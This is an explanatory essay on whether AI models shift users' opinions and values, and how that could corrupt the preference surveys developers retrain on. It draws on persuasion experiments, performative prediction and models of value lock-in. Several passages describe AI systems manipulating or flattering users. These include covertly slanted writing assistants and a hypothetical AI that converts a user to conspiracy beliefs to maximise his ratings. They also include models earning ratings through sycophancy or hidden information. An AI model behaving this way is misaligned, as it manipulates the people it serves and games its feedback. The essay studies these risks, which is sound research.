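If answers differ between two surveys, it would help to know which models respondents had been using, so that researchers could compare people who switched to a new model with people who kept the old one. PRISM identifies the model behind every response that participants rated. For their earlier experience, it reports how familiar they were with language models, how often they used them and for what, but not which models they used. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise describe their samples by how much people used AI. Anthropic's interviewees all used Claude, but Claude is a family of models that also changes.

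## Whether people's stated values change with the AI models they use

A developer's measurements can fail in the way Lucas described only if the behavior of current models changes how people judge AI responses. Evidence that AI influences people is not enough to show this.

If every chatbot made its users slightly more ambitious by the same amount, surveys under the old and new models would both include this effect, and the old answers would still be a good guide. The old answers would mislead only if the two models influenced users differently and that influence either lasted until people judged the new model or was renewed by regular use.

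Which part of people's thinking changes also matters. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers, from momentary wants to abstract values, and argues that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. Someone choosing between two chatbot answers about prison sentences may rely on an opinion about prisons, a basic value such as security, or an expectation that a chatbot should present both sides. Preference data mix all three, while most experiments have measured only opinions.

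### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third, chosen at random, wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for half of this group and criticise it for the other half.

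In a survey later in the same session, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant moved answers by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction. Psychologists usually count effects of this size as small. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. The researchers did not question anyone again, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

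Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. AI autocomplete suggestions in favour of the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

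The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could track how each person's views changed. Those who wrote with the slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who had used an assistant considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

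These experiments are good evidence that a model's slant can change the opinions people report soon afterwards. But the researchers chose strong slants. Two successive versions of a commercial model are unlikely to differ as much on a single issue, so any difference in their effects on opinion would probably be smaller.

### Chatbots that argue a case

Conversations can move opinions further. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved by 8.3 points when the researchers told the model only to be persuasive, and by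 10.6 when they told it to supply facts and evidence. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A second set of experiments followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI models changed opinions more than any group of humans did. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

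The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the fading happens early. About 14 per cent of the effect on opinions remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have remained if it had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month.

Developers can take six months or more to turn a survey into a published result, so the effect of a single conversation would have largely worn off by then. Regular use is another matter. Suppose that someone has one such conversation a month, that each moves their opinion by 10 points in the same direction, and that 40 per cent of the accumulated effect is left a month later. Just after each conversation, the total approaches

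10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and just before the next one it is still about 6.7. The true figure would probably be lower. People who already agree have less room to move, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots that argue the opposite.

Everyday chatbots also aren't usually instructed to persuade people. Participants in the 2026 experiments were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They add that how much material people see varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a very persuasive model that few people consult about politics may have little effect on public opinion. Other experiments are even less like ordinary life. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12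 faces looked more sad or more happy, and changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI disagreed. People care much less about such a judgment than about their view of the death penalty.

A developer who sees opinions shift in a survey can't assume that people's choices have shifted too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found that the combinations that changed attitudes most were no better than the rest at changing behaviour. PRISM similarly found only a weak link between the qualities people rated as important and those that guided their choices.

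A model's effect on how people compare responses may matter more for training than its effect on their opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations with a model that had a position to defend. The model was sycophantic towards almost everyone. This did not influence how far people's opinions moved, but it affected how they experienced the conversation. People who compare chatbot responses are reporting on that experience, so a model's manner could change preference data without changing political opinions.

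### Moral judgments and basic values

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that did not fade. The researchers asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

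When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

These figures are harder to interpret because the persuasive chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Someone who would normally rate an act 7 may give it an 8 on a particular day, and will probably give a lower rating next time with or without a chatbot. Part of the change could be this natural return towards the usual rating. The neutral condition doesn't rule this out, since its average combines high and low first ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional checks excluded this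 explanation. However, only 26 people contributed to the figures for strictness, and the effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the offenders was weak and inconsistent. Participants may also have changed their minds about these particular acts without changing any broader moral value.

Researchers often measure basic values directly with a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It distinguishes values that concern one's own interests, such as achievement and independence, from values that concern other people and the social order. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave it to 200 American adults three times in one session, each time after the participants had written advice for someone facing a dilemma. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini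 for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and had not mentioned values.

After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal values than the readers did. The difference was 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from values about personal success and status. Participants hardly lowered their ratings of concern for others. The difference had almost disappeared by the third questionnaire, which followed a dilemma that everyone handled without AI.

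The study comes closer to ordinary use than the persuasion experiments, because the models were not pushing a position, but it only weakly supports the parallel with Lucas. All three models moved people in about the same direction, and with 50 people per model, the researchers could reliably have detected only differences between models of about 0.37 points or more. The conversations also took longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent on the dilemma. If the result holds up, a developer who asks about people's values right after a chat may get different answers from one who asks an hour later.

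### A month with the same model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to change a model's behaviour and then follow its users for weeks. The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

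After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold versions had risen by 0.19, which over the 19 further sessions comes to

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.8 points

and accounts for the whole change. More than half of it came from people warming to the colder model.

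Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, "like those typically used for AI training", overstate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking model in the long run. That error could change a developer's decision. Suppose making a model warmer lowers its accuracy by the equivalent of 6 points. With that loss included, the warmer model is ahead by 5 points on first impressions but behind by 2 after a month.

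Not every rating moved in this way. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, so a developer who trains mainly on judgments of helpfulness would have less to worry about than one who trains on general appeal. Over time, people who talked about personal and emotional matters came to find the model less helpful than people who talked about politics did.

The trial also provides some of the best evidence that models affect what people expect of AI. Those who talked with the warmer versions came to see the AI more as a friend and less as a tool, and more strongly intended to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use also changed people's beliefs about whether AI can be conscious. At the same time, they felt less and less understood by the model. People's wish for a certain kind of AI can evidently grow while their enjoyment of it declines, so a developer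 would get a different answer depending on whether it asked what people want or what they enjoy.

Developers have been making models more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on this trait from 1 to 10, and the average rose by almost one point a year. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a little over a quarter of its strongest setting. People liked moderate levels best, so the effect of a further increase would depend on how relationship-seeking models already were.

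In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Italian adults to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large for four weekly conversations about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Participants kept the same model and topic, so researchers can compare how people's views developed with different models. However, participants themselves reported how much each conversation had changed their opinion, and the writing experiments showed that people are poor judges of this. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 are in the final data. If people who disliked their model tended to drop out, those who remained would seem more receptive to it than a typical user.

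### When the model itself changes

A change of model version most closely resembles Lucas's changes of regime, because the developer replaces the old behaviour for everyone at once. The 2025 persuasion experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the stage that includes training on preference data. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random, so the comparison is good evidence that retraining can change how strongly a model influences its users.

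A change of style can have a similar effect. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models normally wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of models to about 55 words and made them wait as long as a human would take to type, the models' effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. A developer that shortened its model's answers for convenience might also reduce the model's influence on political opinion. However, the models in both sets of experiments were instructed to persuade, and the difference may be smaller without such instructions.

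In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of new model versions in everyday use. They hypothesize that models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, which makes people more confident in what they already believed and narrows the range of views. They examined 837,989 conversations from a website that offered access to OpenAI's models for about a year, and picked out the ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages. They measured how varied these ideas were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely unrelated).

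The researchers could study three dates on which the website switched to a newer version. At each one, they looked for a kink, a sudden change in the slope of the trend in diversity. If diversity had been falling by 0.001 a week and began to fall by 0.003 a week from the day of the switch, the kink would be −0.002. Most other influences change gradually and would not produce a kink on that day. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches.

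Other results are less clear. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model. At one of the three switches, the result depended on the measure of diversity. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for who they were, what language they wrote in and how long they had used the site. All six measures then suggested that diversity fell after new versions, but the result was statistically significant for only two, neither of them the main measure.

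Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A school term that began in the same week as a switch could also produce a kink. More importantly, the variety of topics in people's messages is an indirect measure of their values. If users began to ask more about religion and less about politics, diversity might fall without anyone changing their mind about either. Diversity could also stay the same while everyone's opinions moved in one direction. The study is some evidence that people write differently when the model changes, but weak evidence that their values change.

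When a developer withdraws a model, its users may discover that they valued something they had taken for granted. There are reports of distress after companion services broke down or changed, but Kirk and colleagues describe them as circumstantial. Their own trial offers a partial test, because all the participants knew they would lose daily access after four weeks. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose mainly in the final week, and it averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. This shows that people were attached to a model they were about to lose. Researchers would have to question people before and after a model is replaced to learn whether the loss changes what they want from the next one.

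### Measuring again what developers train on

None of these studies changed a model's behaviour and then repeated a developer's own value measurement with the same people. Kirk and colleagues came closest, since they randomly varied one trait and collected ratings similar to those developers use, but each participant rated only the version they had been given. A developer replacing a warm model with a cold one needs to know how people used to the warm model will judge the cold one, both on the first day and some weeks later. Ratings from people who used the cold version from the start may not predict this, because those people never got used to a warmer one.

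There is even less evidence on whether using AI models changes what people expect of AI, which is what a developer drafting written principles asks the public about. The developer might ask whether a chatbot should take sides on political questions, or when it should refuse a request. Friendship with a chatbot and beliefs about its consciousness are related to these expectations, but someone could come to see a chatbot as a friend and still want it to follow the same rules. The persuasion experiments don't fill this gap either, because a person who has changed their mind about the death penalty may not have changed their view of how a chatbot should discuss it.

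## What repeated measurement and retraining lead to

AI developers repeatedly measure what people want, and many of the people they ask have been using an earlier model. The effect of that model on its users might build up over many rounds of measurement and retraining, or each round might correct the last. Computer scientists have worked out when each of these happens in a simpler loop, in which a model's predictions about people change what they do.

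### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges applicants it considers risky a higher interest rate, and the higher payments push some of them into default. The bank's next set of data therefore partly reflects its own model. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict.

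Predictions can cause or prevent the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, compares two hospital models. If the first predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. The second predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient may never come back.

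Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with a function, the distribution map, which gives the data that people generate while a particular model is in use. Retraining then repeats one step:

new model = the model with the smallest average error on data generated under the old model

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

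Suppose a website predicts how many videos its average visitor will watch in a week, and promotes videos harder when the prediction is higher. As a result, the average visitor watches 10 videos plus half the predicted number. Before the website predicts anything, it measures an average of 10. It predicts 10, and visitors watch 15. It retrains and predicts 15, and they watch 17.5. Both numbers settle at 20, where the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it, even though visitors would watch only 10 without the website's influence.

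If the average is instead 10 plus 1.2 times the prediction, the measurements are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. If higher predictions discourage visitors, so that the average is 10 minus half the prediction, the measurements are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and they settle at about 6.7.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. *γ* and *β* depend on how the developer scores errors. *γ* measures how sharply the score worsens as the model moves away from the best one, and *β* measures how strongly a shift in the data can affect the direction in which training adjusts the model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. With the usual squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal in the video example, so retraining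 converges when *ε* is below 1, and the distance halves every round when *ε* is 0.5.

Retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions is missing. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 when it is lower. No single prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

### Stable models that serve people badly

A stable model fits the data that people generate under its influence, but a different model might do better once people had responded to that model instead. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. They also distinguish between a company predicting accurately by learning what people do and doing so by steering them towards more predictable behaviour.

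Retraining can settle on accurate predictions that don't minimise the bank's error, as a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows when adapted to loans. Suppose that 70 per cent of one group of borrowers and 30 per cent of another would default if the bank's predictions had no effect. Each percentage point by which the prediction for a group exceeds 50 per cent raises that group's default rate by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount. Retraining settles at predictions of 75 and 25 per cent, which match the resulting default rates exactly. If the bank instead predicts 83 and 17 per cent, the true rates become about 77 and 23 per cent. These predictions are too extreme, but their average squared error is 0.183 rather than 0.188 because the two groups are easier to tell apart. A bank that cared only about this error would therefore gain by pushing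 its riskier borrowers further towards default.

Stability can also be much worse than the alternatives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst model available. An invented case shows how this could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the developer chooses how much background its model adds to an answer, from 0 to 10. Users come to appreciate background as they get used to it, so the value they place on each unit is 0.8 times the amount they currently receive. Reading it also takes effort:

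net benefit = value per unit × amount − amount² / 2

When users receive 5 units of background, they value each unit at 4, and the net benefit is 7.5. The developer measures this value and calculates that cutting the amount to 4 would raise the benefit to 8. But users appreciate background less when they receive less of it, so the value falls to 3.2 and the benefit to 4.8. The next measurement leads the developer to cut the amount to 3.2. Further rounds move the amount towards zero, where the benefit is also zero. An amount of 10 would have given a benefit of 30.

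Every survey in this example is accurate, and every change would have helped if users' tastes had stayed the same. The developer repeats the mistake of Lucas's economist in each round and never learns from the data that the opposite policy would have been better.

### How the loop differs from Lucas's

Economists had worried about performative forecasts long before. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast from an authoritative source changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast smoothly, without sudden jumps, there is always some forecast that comes true after publication, such as 20 in the video example.

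Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences between that older work and performative prediction:

- The economists considered one central forecast of the whole economy. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and these change individual behaviour.
- The economists were concerned with how the outcome responds. In machine learning, the information that goes into a prediction can change too. For a chatbot, this would mean that people ask different questions as well as prefer different answers.
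- A machine-learning model has a limited form and may not fit the data perfectly even at its best. This is why a stable model need not be the one with the smallest error.

The distribution map has much the same role as Lucas's function linking people's behaviour to the policy rule. But Lucas wanted to derive that function from a theory of what people expect, and performative prediction requires no such theory. The institution releases a model, observes what happens and retrains. This suits a developer that doesn't understand why its users change, but each mistaken version affects those users until the next one replaces it.

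The basic framework also assumes that a given model always generates the same data, regardless of when the developer releases it or which models came before. Lucas's households do not fit this assumption because they take time to discover a new policy. Neither do the chatbot users in Kirk and colleagues' trial, whose ratings of the same model changed over a month.

### What newer work adds

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) writes that the same problem is central to the Lucas critique. He proves that an institution can always find predictions that match what happens on average, even if people's responses jump, though it may have to choose some of the predictions at random. In the example with no stable prediction, it could predict exactly one half for half the people and just below one half for the rest. Half of the outcomes would then be 0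 and half 1, as predicted.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still be of little use. Suppose the public trusts a forecaster so completely that an event happens with exactly the probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster always announces 50 per cent, the event happens half the time, and the record looks flawless. But nobody could use these forecasts to tell one case from another. If the forecaster had announced 0 or 100 per cent instead, every forecast would have been correct. Someone who examined the data might also conclude that the forecaster had no influence on events.

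Two papers from 2026 develop the idea of combining models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that a broad class of methods that learn continually from new data reach stability by combining models. The methods only have to do almost as well, on average, as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* examines how many releases an institution needs to reach stability, since putting a new model into use is expensive even when data and computing are cheap. Finding a single stable model can be too hard for any known fast algorithm, and sometimes no such model exists.

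A related problem arises when developers train new language models on text that older ones wrote. After several generations, the text can lose variety or degenerate, which researchers call model collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews evidence that fresh human data, or human data accumulated over time, can prevent collapse, and reports similar results of its own.

Accumulated data help less when the model has influenced the people who supply the data. If the website in the video example trains on all its past measurements instead of only the latest, its predictions run 10, 12.5, 13.75 and 14.5. They still end up at 20, but more slowly. Even new answers written by people may reflect the model those people have been using.

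A trial on a small group before release may not reveal the problem either. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that influence both a sample of people and the wider population. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the trial makes the model look better than it is. The paper applies its results to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, imagining a job centre that sends people to training courses if it predicts they will be unemployed long-term. The more people the centre sends, the weaker the guarantee about how well its model will work elsewhere. The guarantee limits the worst possible error, so the actual error may be much smaller.

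### AI assistants and values that move

An institution can eventually check its predictions about defaults or videos against what happened. Values are harder to check, because a developer sees only what people report, and the values that suit people may also change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), at Google DeepMind, modeled this mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They are mainly concerned with value lock-in, in which AI helps keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances.

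Each simulated person has a personal AI assistant. The person's values are V, the assistant's record of those values is M, and the values that would serve the person best in current conditions are E. All three are positions in a space with 60 dimensions. At each step, the assistant updates its record:

new M = M + *u* × (V − M)

and the person's values change as well:

new V = V + *a* × (M − V) + *e* × (E − V) + pull of friends + random change

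The assistant pulls the person towards its record with strength *a*, and experience pulls the person towards E with strength *e*. By default, *a* and *u* are 0.1, and *e* and the strength of friends' pull are 0.05. The main simulations contain 1,000 people and run for 10,000 steps.

The assistant wants nothing of its own here. It causes trouble because its record is always slightly out of date, so it pulls people towards their own past. When E moves at a steady speed, people follow it with a delay of

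(*a* + *u*) / (*u* × *e*) steps

The delay is 20 steps with no pull from the assistant, 40 with the default settings, and 120 if *a* rises to 0.5. If *a* stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the delay is 24.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in E, which might come from a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis. They measured how long people took to regain 90 per cent of their earlier wellbeing, which in the model depends on how close V and M are to E. Recovery time increased with the strength of the assistant's pull, and rose sharply when *a* was above 0.25 and *u* was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme change at step 30, people with *a* at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with *a* at 0.5 were still far from E when the run ended at step 150.

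People in the second group kept using their assistants heavily. In this model, their use depends on whether the assistant agrees with them, not on whether it serves them well. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the assistant's outdated record from the user.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away in their main model, so the group with the stronger pull would have recovered in time. If the other settings had their default values, the remaining distance would halve about every 30 steps with the weaker pull and about every 90 with the stronger. The run appeared to show lock-in because it ended 120 steps after the shock.

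The delay can spread to institutions. In one extension, E partly follows what people value, as laws and customs do. If the strength of this effect equals *e*, society changes at half the speed it otherwise would, even without AI. With the default assistant, it changes at a third of that speed, and with *a* at 0.5, at a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

In another extension, the developer's written principles also pull on the assistant's record. This has a permanent effect on users because the principles don't change. If the principles pull on the record as strongly as the user does, and the other settings keep their defaults, people who face constant conditions end up halfway between what suits them and what the developer wrote. This result leaves out the influence of friends. Groups with different needs also become more alike, even if they never meet.

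Whether lock-in is bad depends on which way E moves. In the model, every move towards E is an improvement, but E could reward people for abandoning protections for human rights. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that holds people to their earlier values might do some good in that case.

### Surveys that return the model's own values

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, illustrates its connection to the developers' surveys. One AI model serves everybody, and its values stay fixed until the developer retrains it. Each month, the AI pulls users towards its values with strength 0.3, while experience pulls them towards what suits their circumstances with strength 0.1.

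Put the AI at 1 and users' circumstances at 0, and let users start at 0. After one month they are at 0.3, then 0.48, then 0.59. They settle where the two pulls balance:

0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V, so V = 0.75

The developer now surveys its users, who honestly report 0.75. Their circumstances alone would have led them to 0, so the survey mostly reflects the model they have been using. If the developer moves the AI to 0.75 and waits, users settle at 0.56. The next round brings them to 0.42 and the one after to 0.32. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so it takes eight rounds to bring users down to 0.1, or eight years with one survey and one new model a year.

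If experience has no effect on users' values, those values settle at 1. The survey results then match the AI's values, so retraining changes nothing and the gap never closes. The same would happen if the AI had started at 5 or at −2. Every model is then performatively stable, and the developer's first choice determines what people will value.

Retraining converges in the first case because users move only three-quarters as far as the AI does. It can diverge if training exaggerates what people ask for, as over-optimised models do. If each new model goes 1.5 times as far as the survey result, the AI's distance from 0 grows by a factor of 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, in every round. The AI goes from 1 to 1.13 to 1.27, and each survey seems to justify the next move.

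Qiu and colleagues also give a mathematical version of their lock-in hypothesis, which concerns beliefs about a fact instead of values. Users mistake the AI's summary of their own reports for independent evidence, count their opinions twice, and report their increased confidence back to the AI. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group becomes certain of something false if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

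Trust of 0.1 means treating the other side's information as a tenth as reliable as stated. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 1. In simulations, beliefs converged to the truth when this product was 0.9, but every run ended in a false belief when it was 1.1.

The AI may trust each user less as the number of users grows, so even millions of users may not push the product past this threshold. If the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among them, the product equals the users' trust in the AI, which exceeds 1 only if users rate the AI's information above their own.

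### Which self should count

In the illustration, 0 stood for what suits people's circumstances, so it was clear which way the AI ought to move. Real developers have no such number, and people may change their minds about what is good for them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind at each moment determines how they rate the AI's actions, and those actions can change that state. The developer has to decide which ratings the AI should try to maximise.

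One of their examples is Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, and as a believer he rates each later one at +100. Over ten exchanges, an AI that counts his rating at each moment collects

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

and it collects nothing by leaving him alone. It therefore converts him, even though the original Bob would object to every step.

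Counting only Bob's initial ratings protects him here, but not if he is already a believer when the developer measures his preferences. The AI then keeps him a believer and draws him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and note that measuring again may not undo it, because Bob will ask for more of the same. The same thing happens in the reduced model when experience has no pull.

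An AI that acts on people's initial ratings can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that acts on his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
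|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI may block a change of mind or make the person miserable |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| Those the person would have given without the AI | The AI may still push people, and gives up on helping their judgment improve |
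| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how the person develops | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those of one self that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose, and the AI may still lead people away from that self |
| Those of every possible self, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Often the AI may only do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the second answer, because people judge a response after reading it. An AI can then earn a good rating by flattering them or hiding information. Training over a long series of exchanges with a reward model that the developer estimated earlier is closer to the third answer.

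Mathematics alone cannot settle the choice. Suppose Bob dislikes exercise, rather than conspiracy theories, and comes to love it after the AI talks him into a first run. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now approve of what the AI did. Teachers and therapists also change what people want, and people often go to them for that reason.

Two of the answers depend directly on how Bob would have developed without the AI, and the last compares every result with a world in which the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to establish in practice. It is even harder to establish for a chatbot that much of the public already uses, since people who avoid it still talk to its users.

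Economists who apply the Lucas critique usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that policy doesn't change people's tastes, so they can judge the old and new policies by the same tastes. If a new AI model does change people's tastes, a developer could predict their reactions perfectly and still not know whether the model was an improvement. Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory of which wishes count manage to help friends whose wishes change.

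### Models that assume the influence they study

None of these models is evidence that AI changes people's values. Tomašev and colleagues' equations assume that the assistant always pulls people towards its record, so a stronger pull necessarily leaves them further behind. By default the assistant's pull is twice as strong as that of experience, but this ratio does not come from data, and a step does not correspond to any number of days. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records to test retraining, but had to assume how applicants would respond. In another simulation by Qiu and colleagues, 100 language-model agents came to share one opinion after consulting a common authority, but the researchers had told the agents how much to trust it.

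The assumed direction of the influence may also be wrong. In the month-long trial, people came to like the colder models more, as a pull towards the AI would suggest, but they also tired of the warmer ones. If tiring is the stronger effect, a developer might make its model warmer because people like that at first, then colder once the novelty has gone, then warmer again, which would produce swings rather than lock-in.

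The objection is weaker against Carroll and colleagues, whose examples are meant only to prove that each way of choosing a self can fail. The conflict exists whenever an AI can change how people judge it. But if the changes are slight, the different selves will agree about nearly everything, and a developer can usually ignore the problem.

What the models do establish is which quantities a developer would need to know. In the reduced version, the share of the AI's position that ends up in the survey is

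*a* / (*a* + *e*)

If *a* is 0.01 instead of 0.3, and *e* is still 0.1, the share is 9 per cent, and one round of retraining removes most of the error. In the experiments so far, the effect of a single conversation mostly fades. This is compatible with a figure this low, although the experiments did not measure it.

A weak pull can still matter where experience corrects people even more weakly. Someone who gets unnecessary medical warnings every day soon finds out whether they are useful, but someone used to a chatbot that declines to discuss elections may never find out whether they would have preferred one that discussed them. If *a* is 0.01 and *e* only 0.002, the share is 83 per cent, but users would approach that level very slowly. After a year they would have moved only 11 per cent of the way to the AI's position, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The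 pull would continue only if the new version leaned the same way, which is likely if the developer trained both versions on similar principles and data.

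## Measuring values so that the results survive retraining

AI developers can adapt economists' responses to the Lucas critique to find out how value measurements depend on the models people use. These methods differ in the resources they require and the errors they leave uncorrected.

### Two models at the same time

The most direct design runs two behaviour regimes side by side. A developer randomly assigns each user one of two versions of its model, lets people get used to it, and then asks both groups the same questions. The random assignment means the groups start out alike, so a large difference in their answers must come from the models.

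The following numbers are invented. Suppose the developer wants to know whether people support the principle that a chatbot should ask for a reason before explaining something legal but dangerous, such as a two-week fast. After three months, 60 per cent of those with a cautious model support the principle, and 48 per cent of those with a permissive one do.

A developer that had released only the cautious model would keep the principle because 60 per cent of its users want it. One that had released only the permissive model would leave it out because only 48 per cent do. Each could repeat its survey every year and get the same answer, but would still be wrong about what would happen if it changed its policy. The first would expect support to stay at 60 per cent after it dropped the principle, when support would fall to 48 per cent. The second would expect the principle to remain a minority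 view after it was adopted, although a majority would support it once they had lived with it.

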